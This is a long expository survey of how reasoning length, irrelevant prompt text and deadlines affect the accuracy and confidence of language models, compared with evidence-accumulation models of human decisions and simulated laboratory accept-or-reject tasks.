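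In Bogdan's statistical model, asking for reasoning lowered accuracy on the unsettled questions by 17.3 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 7.7 to 25.5. There was no such drop on the control questions. The effect was clearest in the mid-sized and larger open models. It was in the same direction but less certain in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

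Bogdan explains the drop by meta-uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how reliable one's own evidence is. Each new cue gives the reasoner some information about the question but also commits it more firmly to a view of how far to trust its evidence. Bogdan treats this commitment as a drawback. The most valid cues come first, so later ones add less and less information. Once the drawback of another cue outweighs its benefit, the reasoner should stop, even if computation takes no time or resources.

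The experiment supports the prediction better than it supports this explanation. Bogdan planned to sort the questions by a measured score for meta-uncertainty, based partly on how much a model's answers varied between prompts and runs, but the main experiment sorted them by type. It therefore shows that a request to reason affects forecasts and invented scenarios differently from arithmetic and probability, but those groups differ in many ways besides meta-uncertainty.

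The scoring also allows a simpler explanation, because the score partly measures how readily a model chooses "cannot be determined". A model that always chose that option would get all 31 unsettled questions right. A request to think step by step may suggest that there is an answer to find, and a model that has written seven steps may be more likely to end with a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected a similar tendency towards definite answers in *AbstentionBench*.

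The control questions cannot rule out the possibility that reasoning only makes models more willing to commit, because models do well on them by reasoning towards a definite answer. A better control would be a set of solvable questions that also offer "cannot be determined" as an option. If this explanation is right, reasoning should make models choose that option less often there too, and their accuracy should rise. The meta-uncertainty account predicts a loss only where the evidence is unreliable, so measuring the reliability of the evidence separately would test that account more directly.

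In a small pilot with Mistral-7B, an older open model, the effect of reasoning before answering differed between two questions. On a dilemma about whether a firm should commit to a shared auditing standard, the model chose "cannot be determined" in all three direct answers and never after reasoning. On a question about an invented type of mathematical sequence, it never chose that option when answering directly or in three steps, but did so in two of three runs with each longer prompt. This question asks whether a sequence is "of order 1", but the definition never explains what the order means. Careful reading can reveal a gap like that, but not which countries will sign a treaty. With only three runs per prompt, either result could be chance.

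In the simplest version of the theory, the link to take-the-best also holds only under narrow conditions. Bogdan tried 1,875 combinations of settings in a model with yes-or-no cues, and stopping after exactly one cue was the best policy in only 40 of them. In the others, the best policy was usually to use no cues or all of them. Bogdan's model with continuous quantities produces a wider range of intermediate stopping points, but this relies on further assumptions about how cue reliability varies.

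### Added text that shortens reasoning

A model may also reason less because of other text in its prompt. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, first alone and then after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. The prompt labelled the plays as old data, and the models could use up to 80,000 reasoning tokens in both cases.

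| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after the plays | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after the plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

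Adding text from plays shortened reasoning by 14% to 51%, and every model lost accuracy. The subject of the added text made little difference. When Rodionov and colleagues used mathematical lemmas and proofs instead, the two models they tested shortened their reasoning slightly more than they had with the plays and lost about as much accuracy. An earlier, unrelated exchange in the same conversation also shortened reasoning in most cases, though Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning became slightly longer on the olympiad problems.

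Shorter reasoning did not always lower accuracy much. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, an earlier exchange in the prompt cut Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning by 74%, the largest reduction in the study, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. With the plays in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on the same questions shrank by 66%, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini may have skipped unnecessary checks. In repeated runs on 30 of the olympiad problems, the losses were mostly on the medium and hard ones.

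Most of the reduction in reasoning came after the model had found an answer. On a set of easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B used 3,421 reasoning tokens per problem without the plays and 2,375 with them. It reached its first candidate answer after 797 and 698 tokens respectively. The search for an answer therefore accounted for only about 100 of the 1,046 fewer tokens. The other 950 or so were cut from the reasoning after that answer, where a model usually checks its work.

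A shorter chain of reasoning might contain fewer checks because it was going well. To rule this out, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished chains, removed the last 64 tokens, and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones with different amounts of added text in the prompt. The reasoning before the new tokens was the same for every amount of added text.

| Share of continuations that contain | No added text | 128 tokens added | 16,000 tokens added |
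|---|---|---|---|
| The end of the reasoning | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| "Wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| "But" | 46% | 38% | 20% |
| "Maybe" | 23% | 17% | 9% |

With more added text, the model was more likely to finish and less likely to write words that often introduce a doubt or a check. Since the chains were the same, the added text must have caused the difference.

The added text also raised stated confidence. Rodionov and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to rate its partial solutions on almost the same ten-class scale that Yoon and colleagues used. When the model rated solutions it had written without added text, it chose the top class, "Almost certain", 62.0% of the time if no text was added for the rating and 90.4% of the time if 16,000 tokens were added. But the rise in confidence was small, because the model nearly always chose one of the top two classes, which are ten points apart. If it never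 chose a lower class, its mean confidence rose by about 3 points, from 91% to 94%.

These ratings show that irrelevant text can change a model's confidence in exactly the same reasoning. A system that abstains when its confidence falls below a fixed threshold could therefore behave differently late in a long conversation, even if the threshold worked well on isolated questions. Rodionov and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with accuracy, so the ratings alone don't show that the model was overconfident.

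### What a forced "Wait" restores

If the loss of accuracy comes from missing checks, forcing a check should help. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that two models had written with the plays in the prompt and added "Wait, let's check everything again." The models then continued reasoning, with the plays either kept or removed.

| Condition | Gemma 4 31B, accuracy | Gemma 4 31B, tokens | Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy | Qwen3.5-27B, tokens |
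|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays in the prompt | 67.0% | 6,252 | 67.8% | 16,415 |
| "Wait" added, plays kept | 68.3% | 8,058 | 68.5% | 18,191 |
| "Wait" added, plays removed | 71.8% | 10,301 | 69.3% | 19,865 |
| Problem alone from the start | 72.7% | 9,240 | 74.5% | 28,771 |

With the plays still in the prompt, the forced check recovered 1.3 of the 5.7 points Gemma had lost and 0.7 of Qwen's 6.7. These gains amount to about five problems out of 400 for Gemma and three for Qwen, so either could be due to chance. Removing the plays before the check raised the recovery to 4.8 points for Gemma but only 1.5 for Qwen. The check seems to work much better without the irrelevant text, at least for Gemma.

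Asking for more effort at the start helped more than a late "Wait" while the plays remained. Telling the models to use maximum effort raised Gemma's accuracy after the plays from 67.0% to 70.9% and Qwen's from 67.8% to 70.5%, although Qwen wrote slightly fewer tokens. The same prompt made gpt-oss-120b write 14% more, but its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%.

Further training produced the clearest evidence that shorter reasoning isn't the whole problem. Rodionov and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, a smaller open model, on examples that included irrelevant text. Before this training, adding 32,000 tokens of the plays shortened its reasoning by 29% and lowered its accuracy by 3.1 points on the easier mathematics problems. Afterwards, the plays shortened its reasoning by only 2% but still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points. The added text must therefore also affect how well the model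 reasons. Removing irrelevant material from the prompt is safer than restoring the number of reasoning tokens, which may not restore the accuracy.

### What the probability of an answer measures

Once a model's chain of thought has settled on an answer, the probability the model assigns to that answer may reveal little about whether it is right. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues examined this in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study partly from Amazon, using three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice common-sense questions and classified messages as safe or unsafe. In both tasks, the decision is a single token, such as "B" or "Unsafe", and its probability serves as the model's confidence.

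The models wrote 64 chains of thought for each question. They gave the decision token a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of these chains, depending on the model and task. Their accuracy was far lower. Qwen3-1.7B got 67.5% of the common-sense questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.299. These figures add up to 97.4%, so nearly all of the calibration error is the gap between the model's accuracy and its almost total certainty.

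Yaldiz and colleagues suspected that the decision token merely extracts the conclusion from the reasoning. To test this, they replaced a model's reasoning on one question with its reasoning on another question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to the answer that the substituted reasoning supported in 92% to 100% of cases, and it still gave that answer a probability close to 1, even though the reasoning was about a different question.

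Suppose a model would conclude "Safe" in 70 of 100 chains of thought about the same message and "Unsafe" in the other 30, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 at the decision token. Averaged over all the chains, the probability of "Safe" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. Anyone who sees only one chain sees a probability of 0.99 for the answer that chain reached. That figure leaves out the uncertainty about which chain the model would write, because the chain is already written when the model reaches the decision token.

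Decision tokens still contain some information about confidence. On two sets of messages, their probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72. Small differences between probabilities very close to 1 are evidently informative, although a threshold of 0.95 would miss almost all of them. The replacement test shows that the decision follows the written reasoning, but it doesn't measure whether the network registers the mismatch in some other way.

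Training can make the token more informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the common-sense questions to 73.7% but left its ECE at 0.244. Yaldiz and colleagues added a term that pushes the options' probabilities closer together when the answer is wrong. Accuracy stayed at 73.7%, and the ECE fell to 0.160.

None of these experiments varied a token budget, but they may explain why answer probability was useful to Jurayj and colleagues on competition mathematics. When software cuts off a chain before it reaches a solution, the forced answer can have a low probability because there is no conclusion to extract. Once the chain contains a candidate answer, the probability may jump towards 1 whether or not the model has checked it. A rule that stops the reasoning when answer probability is high would then tend to stop it just before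 the checks begin. Comparing the answers from several independent chains would reveal more of the model's uncertainty, but five chains require about five times as much computation as one, which may exceed a tight limit.

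## People and neural networks answering by a deadline

People in a hurry may look at fewer cues, but they can also consider the same kind of evidence and decide after seeing less of it. Evidence accumulation theory describes the second strategy as lowering the decision threshold, and it predicts how errors should increase under time pressure. Some neural networks now make decisions in the same way.

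### Lowering the threshold

Suppose a person has to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. In the simplest version of the theory, the decision works as follows.

1. The person takes in a brief sample of the movement, which favours one side.
2. They add a point to that side.
3. If neither side is far enough ahead, they take another sample.
4. When one side's lead reaches the threshold, they choose that side.

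Let p be the chance that a sample favours the correct side, q = 1 − p the chance that it favours the wrong one, and k the lead needed for a decision. The chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + (q/p)ᵏ)

and the average number of samples is k(2P − 1) / (p − q). With p = 0.6, this gives:

| Lead needed | Chance of a right answer | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 69% | 3.8 |
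| 3 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 5 | 88% | 19.2 |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 2 cuts the time taken by four fifths but raises the error rate from 12% to 31%. A short run of misleading samples can reach a low threshold, whereas a high one usually leaves time for later samples to outweigh them. The drift-diffusion model, a standard form of the theory, replaces the points with a continuously changing quantity, but the threshold has the same effect.

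Slow answers can still be worse than fast ones when the threshold stays the same. Suppose half the clouds are easy (p = 0.8), half are hard (p = 0.6), and the person needs a lead of 2. Answers after two samples are right 83% of the time, but answers after ten are right only 74% of the time, because most of the clouds that take ten samples are hard. Time pressure lowers accuracy on every cloud, but within one level of time pressure, quicker answers are more likely to be right. For a similar reason, the length of a finished chain of thought helps predict whether its answer is right.

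### Confidence during and after a choice

The simple model doesn't explain confidence well. If every decision comes at a lead of exactly 2, right and wrong answers are based on the same amount of evidence. On clouds of equal difficulty, a well-calibrated person would then report 69% confidence every time, which gives an AUROC of only 0.5.

One solution is to give each option its own total. In *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence*, Berlemont, Martin and colleagues (2020) simulated two groups of neurons that inhibit each other. The first group to reach a threshold determines the choice, and confidence depends on how far behind the other group is at that moment. They fitted the model to the average accuracy and response time of six people judging which way a striped pattern was tilted. The fitted model also reproduced how accuracy and response time varied with each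 person's confidence. People were more confident when they answered faster, as the example with easy and hard clouds would suggest.

Asking people to rate their confidence also changed their decisions. The fitted thresholds were higher in blocks of trials that included confidence ratings (p = 0.03). This is the smallest p-value the test can produce with six people, so the threshold must have risen for all six.

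Another possibility is that people infer their confidence partly from how long the decision took. Atiya, Huys and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining distortions in metacognition with an attractor network model of decision uncertainty*, added a third group of simulated neurons whose activity builds up until the response, with more activity meaning more uncertainty. Although they fitted the model only to the choices and response times of about 1,000 people comparing numbers of dots, it could also account for the participants' confidence ratings.

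These two accounts seem to predict opposite effects of deadlines on confidence. In the model by Berlemont and colleagues, a lower threshold leaves less room for a large difference between the two totals, so confidence should tend to fall. If elapsed time creates uncertainty, a deadline that shortens every decision should make people more confident while their accuracy falls.

Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer proposed a third answer in *Two-Stage Dynamic Signal Detection* (2010). In their theory, evidence keeps accumulating after the choice until the person stops a little later to rate their confidence. Suppose someone chooses at a lead of 2, again with p = 0.6, and takes in four more samples before the rating.

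| Later samples that favour the choice | Final lead | Confidence that fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 92% |
| 3 | 4 | 84% |
| 2 | 2 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | −2 | 31% |

The four samples raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.71 because later evidence tends to support right choices and count against wrong ones. In the last row, the person now thinks the answer they just gave is probably wrong.

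A deadline for a choice needn't worsen a person's confidence rating, provided that the person has time to keep processing after choosing. Pleskac and Busemeyer list, among the known facts about confidence, that time pressure on the choice can improve how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. A language model that has to report its confidence immediately after a forced answer has no comparable second stage of processing, unless it can write more text first.

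### Confidence when people are told to hurry

In experiments, people are generally less confident when told to be fast than when told to be accurate, according to Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*. That fits better with confidence depending on the amount of evidence than with it depending on elapsed time alone.

Shekhar and colleagues' own data are an exception. Sixty people identified noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8, each visible for 0.3 seconds, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The average rating was 3.31 in blocks that emphasised speed and 3.33 in blocks that emphasised accuracy, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.54). But the instructions changed accuracy by only 2 to 3 percentage points, so people had little difference to notice. The researchers think the task, with its eight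 options and changing difficulty, was too complex for the speed instructions to have much effect.

Confidence changed much more clearly with difficulty, falling from 3.50 on images with little noise to 3.14 on images with more. On the easier images, people were also more confident in their right answers and slightly less confident in their wrong ones.

None of these ratings measures calibration, because a 3 on a four-point scale is not a probability. People can also become less confident under time pressure and still be overconfident. In the first example, if a deadline lowers the threshold from 5 to 2, accuracy falls from 88% to 69%. A person whose confidence fell from 88% to 80% would still be 11 points overconfident. To measure calibration under time pressure, an experiment has to ask for probabilities and set deadlines strict enough to cause many more errors.

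### Naming objects at a beep

People who choose their own response times take longer on hard questions, so comparing their fast and slow answers mixes the effects of time and difficulty. Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025) avoided this by fixing when people responded in *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*. They recruited 148 people online to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, into 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck.

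Each participant saw an image and had to click one of 16 buttons when a beep sounded. The beep came 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 milliseconds after the image appeared. This interval stayed the same throughout a block of 210 trials, the first ten of which were practice. About half the participants started with the shortest interval and the rest with the longest. The image stayed visible until the participant responded. Some participants saw colour and grey images, and others saw images with added noise or blur.

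If someone didn't respond within 200 milliseconds of the beep, software recorded a random category, so measured accuracy depends on both recognising the object and clicking in time. For example, a person who is right 80% of the time when they respond, but misses a quarter of the deadlines, would score 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 1/16, or about 62%. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the analysis without the missed trials and found the same general pattern.

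Part of each interval also goes on processes that don't depend on the difficulty of the image. Signals take about 70 milliseconds to get through the retina, and planning and making the response takes several hundred. If these fixed delays add up to 400 milliseconds, moving the beep from 900 to 650 milliseconds halves the time available for the decision. With the beep at 500 milliseconds, accuracy was close to chance by design, and people typically responded more than 100 milliseconds late.

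People's accuracy rose gradually as the beep came later. Noise and blur lowered accuracy overall but barely changed how quickly it rose with more time.

### Networks with several stopping points

An ordinary image-recognition network does a fixed amount of computation and gives one answer. Subramanian and colleagues compared people with four networks that can answer at different stages. They trained all four on ImageNet, tested them on the photographs people had seen, and matched five stopping points in each network to the five beep times.

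| Network | What happens with more computation | Its accuracy curve |
|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | The image passes through more layers, with an exit for an answer at five depths | Rises steeply, then hardly changes |
| SCAN | Similar, but each exit selects the features it needs, and the last answer combines the exits | Rises slowly over a small range |
| ConvRNN | The network runs more cycles through the same layers | Matches people worst overall |
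| CNet | Signals spread gradually, so early answers use partial results | Rises gradually over a wide range, like the human curve |

CNet's overall accuracy curve was the closest to people's, and it was the only network whose curves for individual categories had a correlation above 0.5 with people's. Making MSDNet and SCAN larger or smaller didn't improve their match to people.

CNet's advantage may come from its training objective, which encourages gradual improvement by giving early answers easier targets than late ones. The other networks had no such objective. A version of CNet in which signals passed through one layer at a time also matched people well, so the gradual spreading of signals is probably not the main reason. If the training objective is the reason, CNet's human-like curve shows that a network can learn this pattern, but it is weak evidence about why people have it.

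CNet equalled people on clear images, but with noise or blur its best accuracy fell to as little as 20% of what people achieve without time limits. People's best timed accuracy never fell below 40% of that level. No network kept the same steepness across all levels of noise and blur. An operator who tested CNet only on clear photographs might wrongly conclude that it responds to time limits as people do.

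### RTNet

An experimenter sets when the networks in that comparison stop. RTNet, which Farshad Rafiei, Medha Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev introduced in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (2024), instead stops once it has enough evidence.

An ordinary network has fixed weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another, so it always gives the same output for the same image. RTNet, which identifies digits, has a probability distribution for each weight instead.

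1. Software draws a value for every weight from its distribution, which creates a slightly different network.
2. This network processes the image and produces a score for each of the eight digits.
3. The scores are evidence, and software adds them to a running total for each digit.
4. If no total has reached the threshold, the process repeats with new weights and the same image.
5. The first digit whose total reaches the threshold is the answer, and the number of repetitions is the response time.

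The random weights provide the noise needed for evidence accumulation. They also explain why the same image can lead to a quick, correct answer one time and a slow, wrong one another time.

Rafiei and colleagues tested RTNet on the digit task that provided the confidence ratings above. To match people's average accuracy, they adjusted the noise in the images and used a threshold of 3 for the speed condition and 6 for the accuracy condition. The model's predictions for individual images are therefore better evidence for it than the match in average accuracy, which is no evidence because it was produced by that adjustment. Shekhar and colleagues report that RTNet's choices, response times and confidence predicted those of people on images it had not seen in training, and did so better than those of CNet, MSDNet and a recurrent network called BLNet.

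The match is imperfect, since people change their answers more often than RTNet does when they see the same image again. RTNet also needs so much computation that Rafiei and colleagues could fit it only to the average person, not to each of the 60 people separately.

### How people might compute confidence

RTNet totals the evidence for each digit, so Shekhar and colleagues could use it to compare seven rules for turning that evidence into confidence. One rule uses only the total for the chosen digit. Others convert all eight totals into probabilities, then use either the probability of the chosen digit or the spread of the probabilities. The simplest alternative uses the gap between the two highest totals.

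Suppose the highest total is 6, the second highest is 4, and the other six digits have 1 each. Softmax, the usual formula for turning network outputs into probabilities, gives the top digit a probability of 0.85. If the other six totals rise to 3.9 each, the gap between the top two is still 2, but the top digit's probability falls to 0.53. A person who follows the gap rule would be equally confident in both cases.

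The gap rule fitted people's ratings best. The next best rule compares the probability of the chosen digit with the average probability of the others, and the data were about 337 times less likely under it for the average participant. Softmax and the rule that uses the probability of the chosen digit fitted far worse. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that people use the gap because it is easy to compute and still fairly informative. They add that softmax may be better for learning how reliable a network is, because it uses all the evidence.

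The gap rule's lead is less clear on particular patterns in the data. The runner-up reproduced the effect of difficulty about equally well and the effect of speed instructions significantly better.

All seven rules failed to some degree to reproduce that last effect. Under the gap rule, RTNet's average confidence rose by 0.42, from 3.16 in the speed condition to 3.58 in the accuracy condition, while people's rose by 0.02. Shekhar and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the weak instructions in their experiment, and earlier studies support the direction of the model's prediction. But the researchers fitted RTNet to people's accuracy in each condition, so the model already included the small effect on accuracy. Matching it required doubling the model's threshold, and the model's confidence changed much more than people's did. The experiment therefore supports RTNet as a model of confidence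 across easy and hard images, but not its account of confidence under time pressure.

### A charge for each observation

RTNet's designers set its threshold, but a network can also learn when to stop. Quax and van Gerven (2018), in *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks*, trained a small recurrent network (one that carries information from one step to the next) to tell two handwritten digits apart. At each step it received an image of the digit with new noise and could either answer or take another observation. A right answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer or no answer within 50 steps earned nothing.

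The network learned to take more observations when images were noisier, even at noise levels that hadn't occurred in its training. It received no signal of how noisy an image was. One group of its internal units became more active on noisy images, whichever digit they showed, and may have served as a measure of uncertainty.

Quax and van Gerven then compared training with penalties of 0, 0.005 and 0.01 points per observation. At 0.01, twenty more observations were worthwhile only if they raised the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. The network took fewer observations as the penalty rose. The reduction was largest on very noisy images, the only ones on which accuracy fell, and it fell only slightly. On clearer images, the extra observations had barely improved accuracy.

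People can respond to a new instruction within a single session, whereas this network learned each trade-off through training. The network is more like a language model trained to be brief than one that software interrupts.

At each step, the network had some probability of answering, which changed as evidence came in, so it had no fixed threshold either. When it did answer, it gave its choice a lower probability on long, noisy trials than on short, clear ones. It could have been accepting weaker evidence as time passed, which is sensible when a trial is about to end. The pattern could also result from choosing at random, since even a low probability of answering will produce an answer given enough steps.

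People take longer over a noisy picture even if the noise stays the same throughout a trial. A related network differed from people in this case because each further step gave it identical information, so extra steps didn't help. RTNet avoids this problem by varying its own weights. Two systems can therefore both slow down on noisy images, one because the input keeps changing and the other because its own processing does.

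### Tokens and seconds

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning problems that take people longer also lead reasoning models to write more tokens. They measured tokens rather than seconds because a model's processing time depends more on its hardware than on the problem (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

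The published study used seven kinds of problem. Arithmetic took people and models the least effort, and puzzles from the ARC challenge, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids, took the most. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and people's response times averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven kinds. Five other open models gave similar results.

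The correlation of 0.97 comes from only seven points with very large differences between them, so almost any system that writes more on grid puzzles than on sums would score well. The average correlation of 0.57 within tasks is a stricter test, and it means token counts explain about a third of the variation in people's times within a task.

The match also depends on the task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a match when people and models had to infer the best explanation. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested reasoning models on 50 invented words and found a positive relation for OpenAI's o4-mini, but no general match across the models.

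### What a correlation can establish

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued that if models need extra tokens the way people need extra time, removing those tokens should reduce accuracy. They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at low, medium and high effort and with no chain of thought. In five of six tasks, accuracy barely changed. The model also wrote about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as to add two-digit numbers, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers.

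They suspect that the model learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions, and that it reproduces this pattern whether or not it needs the text. However, the test shows little on very easy problems. A model that can do a sum without written reasoning will get it right at every setting, so its results don't show what the tokens do on a problem it would fail without them.

Hu and Wang found some evidence against a general habit of writing more. They tested two gpt-oss models at three effort settings on easier and harder sums, such as those without and with carrying. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying clearly slowed people down on sums written in digits but only slightly on sums written in words, and the larger model showed a similar difference.

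They also describe earlier work in which models learned to imitate a stronger reasoning model's chains of thought. The correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 for the models that supplied the chains to 0.34 for the imitators. This drop suggests that the match didn't come only from copying long solutions to hard problems, because the imitators should then have kept most of it.

Raising the effort setting barely changed the match. The average correlation, after a standard transformation, was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens across problems. But the settings hardly changed the number of tokens used on arithmetic and had fairly small effects on the other tasks, and the statistical tests were inconclusive. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen under a tight token limit,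 which would cut long chains most and might destroy the correlation.

Another critic, Dujmović, compared the models to a car and people to a bird, since both travel but in different ways. De Varda and colleagues accept that their result doesn't establish a shared mechanism. They defend it as a regularity in behaviour, which could arise because harder problems require more work from almost any system that solves them.

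### Equal averages, different attempts

The match between people and models is incomplete even in behaviour, because an average over attempts can hide when each system stops. In the following invented numbers, both people and models solve an easy puzzle 80% of the time and a hard one 40% of the time.

| | Easy puzzle, solved | Easy puzzle, failed | Easy puzzle, average | Hard puzzle, solved | Hard puzzle, failed | Hard puzzle, average |
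|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, seconds | 40 | 30 | 38 | 90 | 60 | 72 |
| Models, tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

On average, people spend longer and models write more as puzzles get harder. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people spend longer when they succeed, while models write more when they fail.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data on 4,091 human attempts at 400 ARC puzzles. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer chains of thought in models, though the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Among human attempts at the same puzzle, successful ones took about 27% longer than failed ones. Models, however, produced longer chains when they failed.

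People seem to give up on some puzzles early. Among their failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. Controlling for the number of changes roughly halved the time difference between successful and failed attempts, so much of the extra time went into active work on the puzzle. The models' failed reasoning chains contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than successful chains of the same length.

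The evidence is weaker for models than for people, because each model tried each puzzle only once. Any comparison of answers to the same puzzle therefore compares different models, and some of the difference may reflect which models are good at which puzzles. Running one model many times on the same puzzles would avoid this.

The reversal doesn't appear in every task either. On questions about relations between items, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. The groups differed in a joint analysis, but each model had made only five to eight errors. On questions about everyday intuition, the pattern was similar to the one on the ARC puzzles, although the human result could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

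Where the pattern holds, time limits should affect people and models differently. In the invented example, a 75-second deadline would cut off every attempt in which a person would have solved the hard puzzle, while a 5,000-token cap would cut off only attempts the models would have failed. Deadlines might also change how people work, for instance by making them give up sooner, and a model might do better if it had to answer before a long chain of reasoning went wrong. An experiment could test this by giving people and models the same puzzles and stopping both at the same fractions of their usual time or length. If their accuracy fell at different points, the match in average effort would be a poor predictor of how either performs under a limit.

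## Simulated laboratory decisions with hard deadlines

Experiments in automated laboratories keep running while the model reasons. One chemical reaction, for instance, has to stop after 35 seconds. If the model answers after the deadline, a different decision takes effect, and it may be worse than the model's.

Barazandeh and colleagues simulated laboratory decisions with hard deadlines, in which a model read measurements of a sample and chose to accept or reject it. If the answer was late or invalid, the sample was rejected by default, so the model could change the outcome only by accepting it before the deadline.

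### Scoring each decision exactly

The samples were imaginary optical fibres and quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor particles. Each had an optimum process setting z and a sharpness r, which determines how fast quality falls away from the optimum. At setting x, the quality is

h = 0.98 e^(−r(x − z)²)

and the sample is good if h is at least 0.8. There are 21 possible values of z, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and two of r, 1.5 and 3. All 42 combinations are equally likely at the start. At x = 0, 12 of them make the sample good, so its chance of being good before any measurement is about 29%.

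A measurement gives the quality and the distance to the optimum, each with random error of a known size. For example, one fibre at x = 0 had a measured quality of 0.93 (standard deviation 0.05) and a measured distance of 0.17 (standard deviation 0.08). Bayes' rule gives more weight to combinations of z and r that fit these readings. The best fit is z = 0.2 and r = 1.5, a good sample with a quality of 0.92. It is about 2,700 times as probable as the most likely bad sample, which has z = 0.3, r = 3 and a quality of 0.75. Adding the probabilities of all the good combinations gives a probability p of 0.9998 that this fibre is good.

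As under Jeopardy Odds, accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns nothing. Removing the sample deducts another 0.0001 points either way. Accepting has an expected score of 2p − 1, so it is the better choice when p exceeds 1/2. Decision regret is the expected score a model loses by not choosing the best action. Rejecting the fibre in the example has a regret of almost 1, while rejecting a sample with p = 0.6 has a regret of 0.2.

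This method separates poor decisions from bad luck. A model that accepts a sample with p = 0.8 has decided well, even if the sample turns out to be bad.

The models returned only an action, so the study measures the value of their decisions and not their reported confidence. A model could have chosen well and still been very overconfident. But the researchers know p for every sample, so a later experiment could ask the model for its own estimate and compare it with p.

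The exact calculation always finds the best action without a language model, so the results don't support using one on these tasks. In real laboratory work, the probabilities are rarely known and a series of decisions is often needed, whereas the main experiments scored a single final decision for each sample.

### Thinking without a deadline

Most of the experiments used Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model that Anthropic launched in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* lists classification and live support among the model's intended uses. Haiku answered directly in fast mode. In thinking mode, it could write a chain of thought first, with effort set to low unless stated otherwise.

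When response time was ignored, thinking reduced Haiku's average regret on 1,200 decisions from 0.268 to 0.057, a difference of 0.210 (98.75% confidence interval 0.180 to 0.242). Medium and high effort produced no further detectable improvement. High effort slowed the answers, with 91.1% arriving within 10 seconds, compared with 99.8% at low effort.

Much of thinking mode's improvement came from recognising that no time was left for further work. In this first experiment, the model could also ask for more measurements or adjustments, but none could finish before the cutoff. The prompt gave their durations but did not state that the decision was final. Fast mode asked to continue in 265 cases where accepting was best, compared with 56 for thinking mode. This difference accounts for about 70% of the reduction in regret. In the later Haiku experiments that enforced deadlines, the model could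 only accept or reject.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more expensive model, had a regret of 0.062 when it answered without thinking first and 0.047 when it thought first. The 97.5% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −0.001 to 0.030, which includes zero, so the test did not detect a benefit. Sonnet without thinking already did about as well as Haiku with thinking, so it may have had little room to improve.

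### Thinking under a deadline

Barazandeh and colleagues then enforced deadlines on 600 new decisions, starting the clock when the system sent the request. They scored realized utility, the points that the executed actions earned in the simulator.

| Deadline | Haiku's thinking answers on time | Thinking's advantage over fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 seconds | 54.5% | 0.005 |
| 4 seconds | 85.0% | 0.062 |
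| 6 seconds | 97.2% | 0.105 |
| 10 seconds | 99.8% | 0.098 |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 0.123 |

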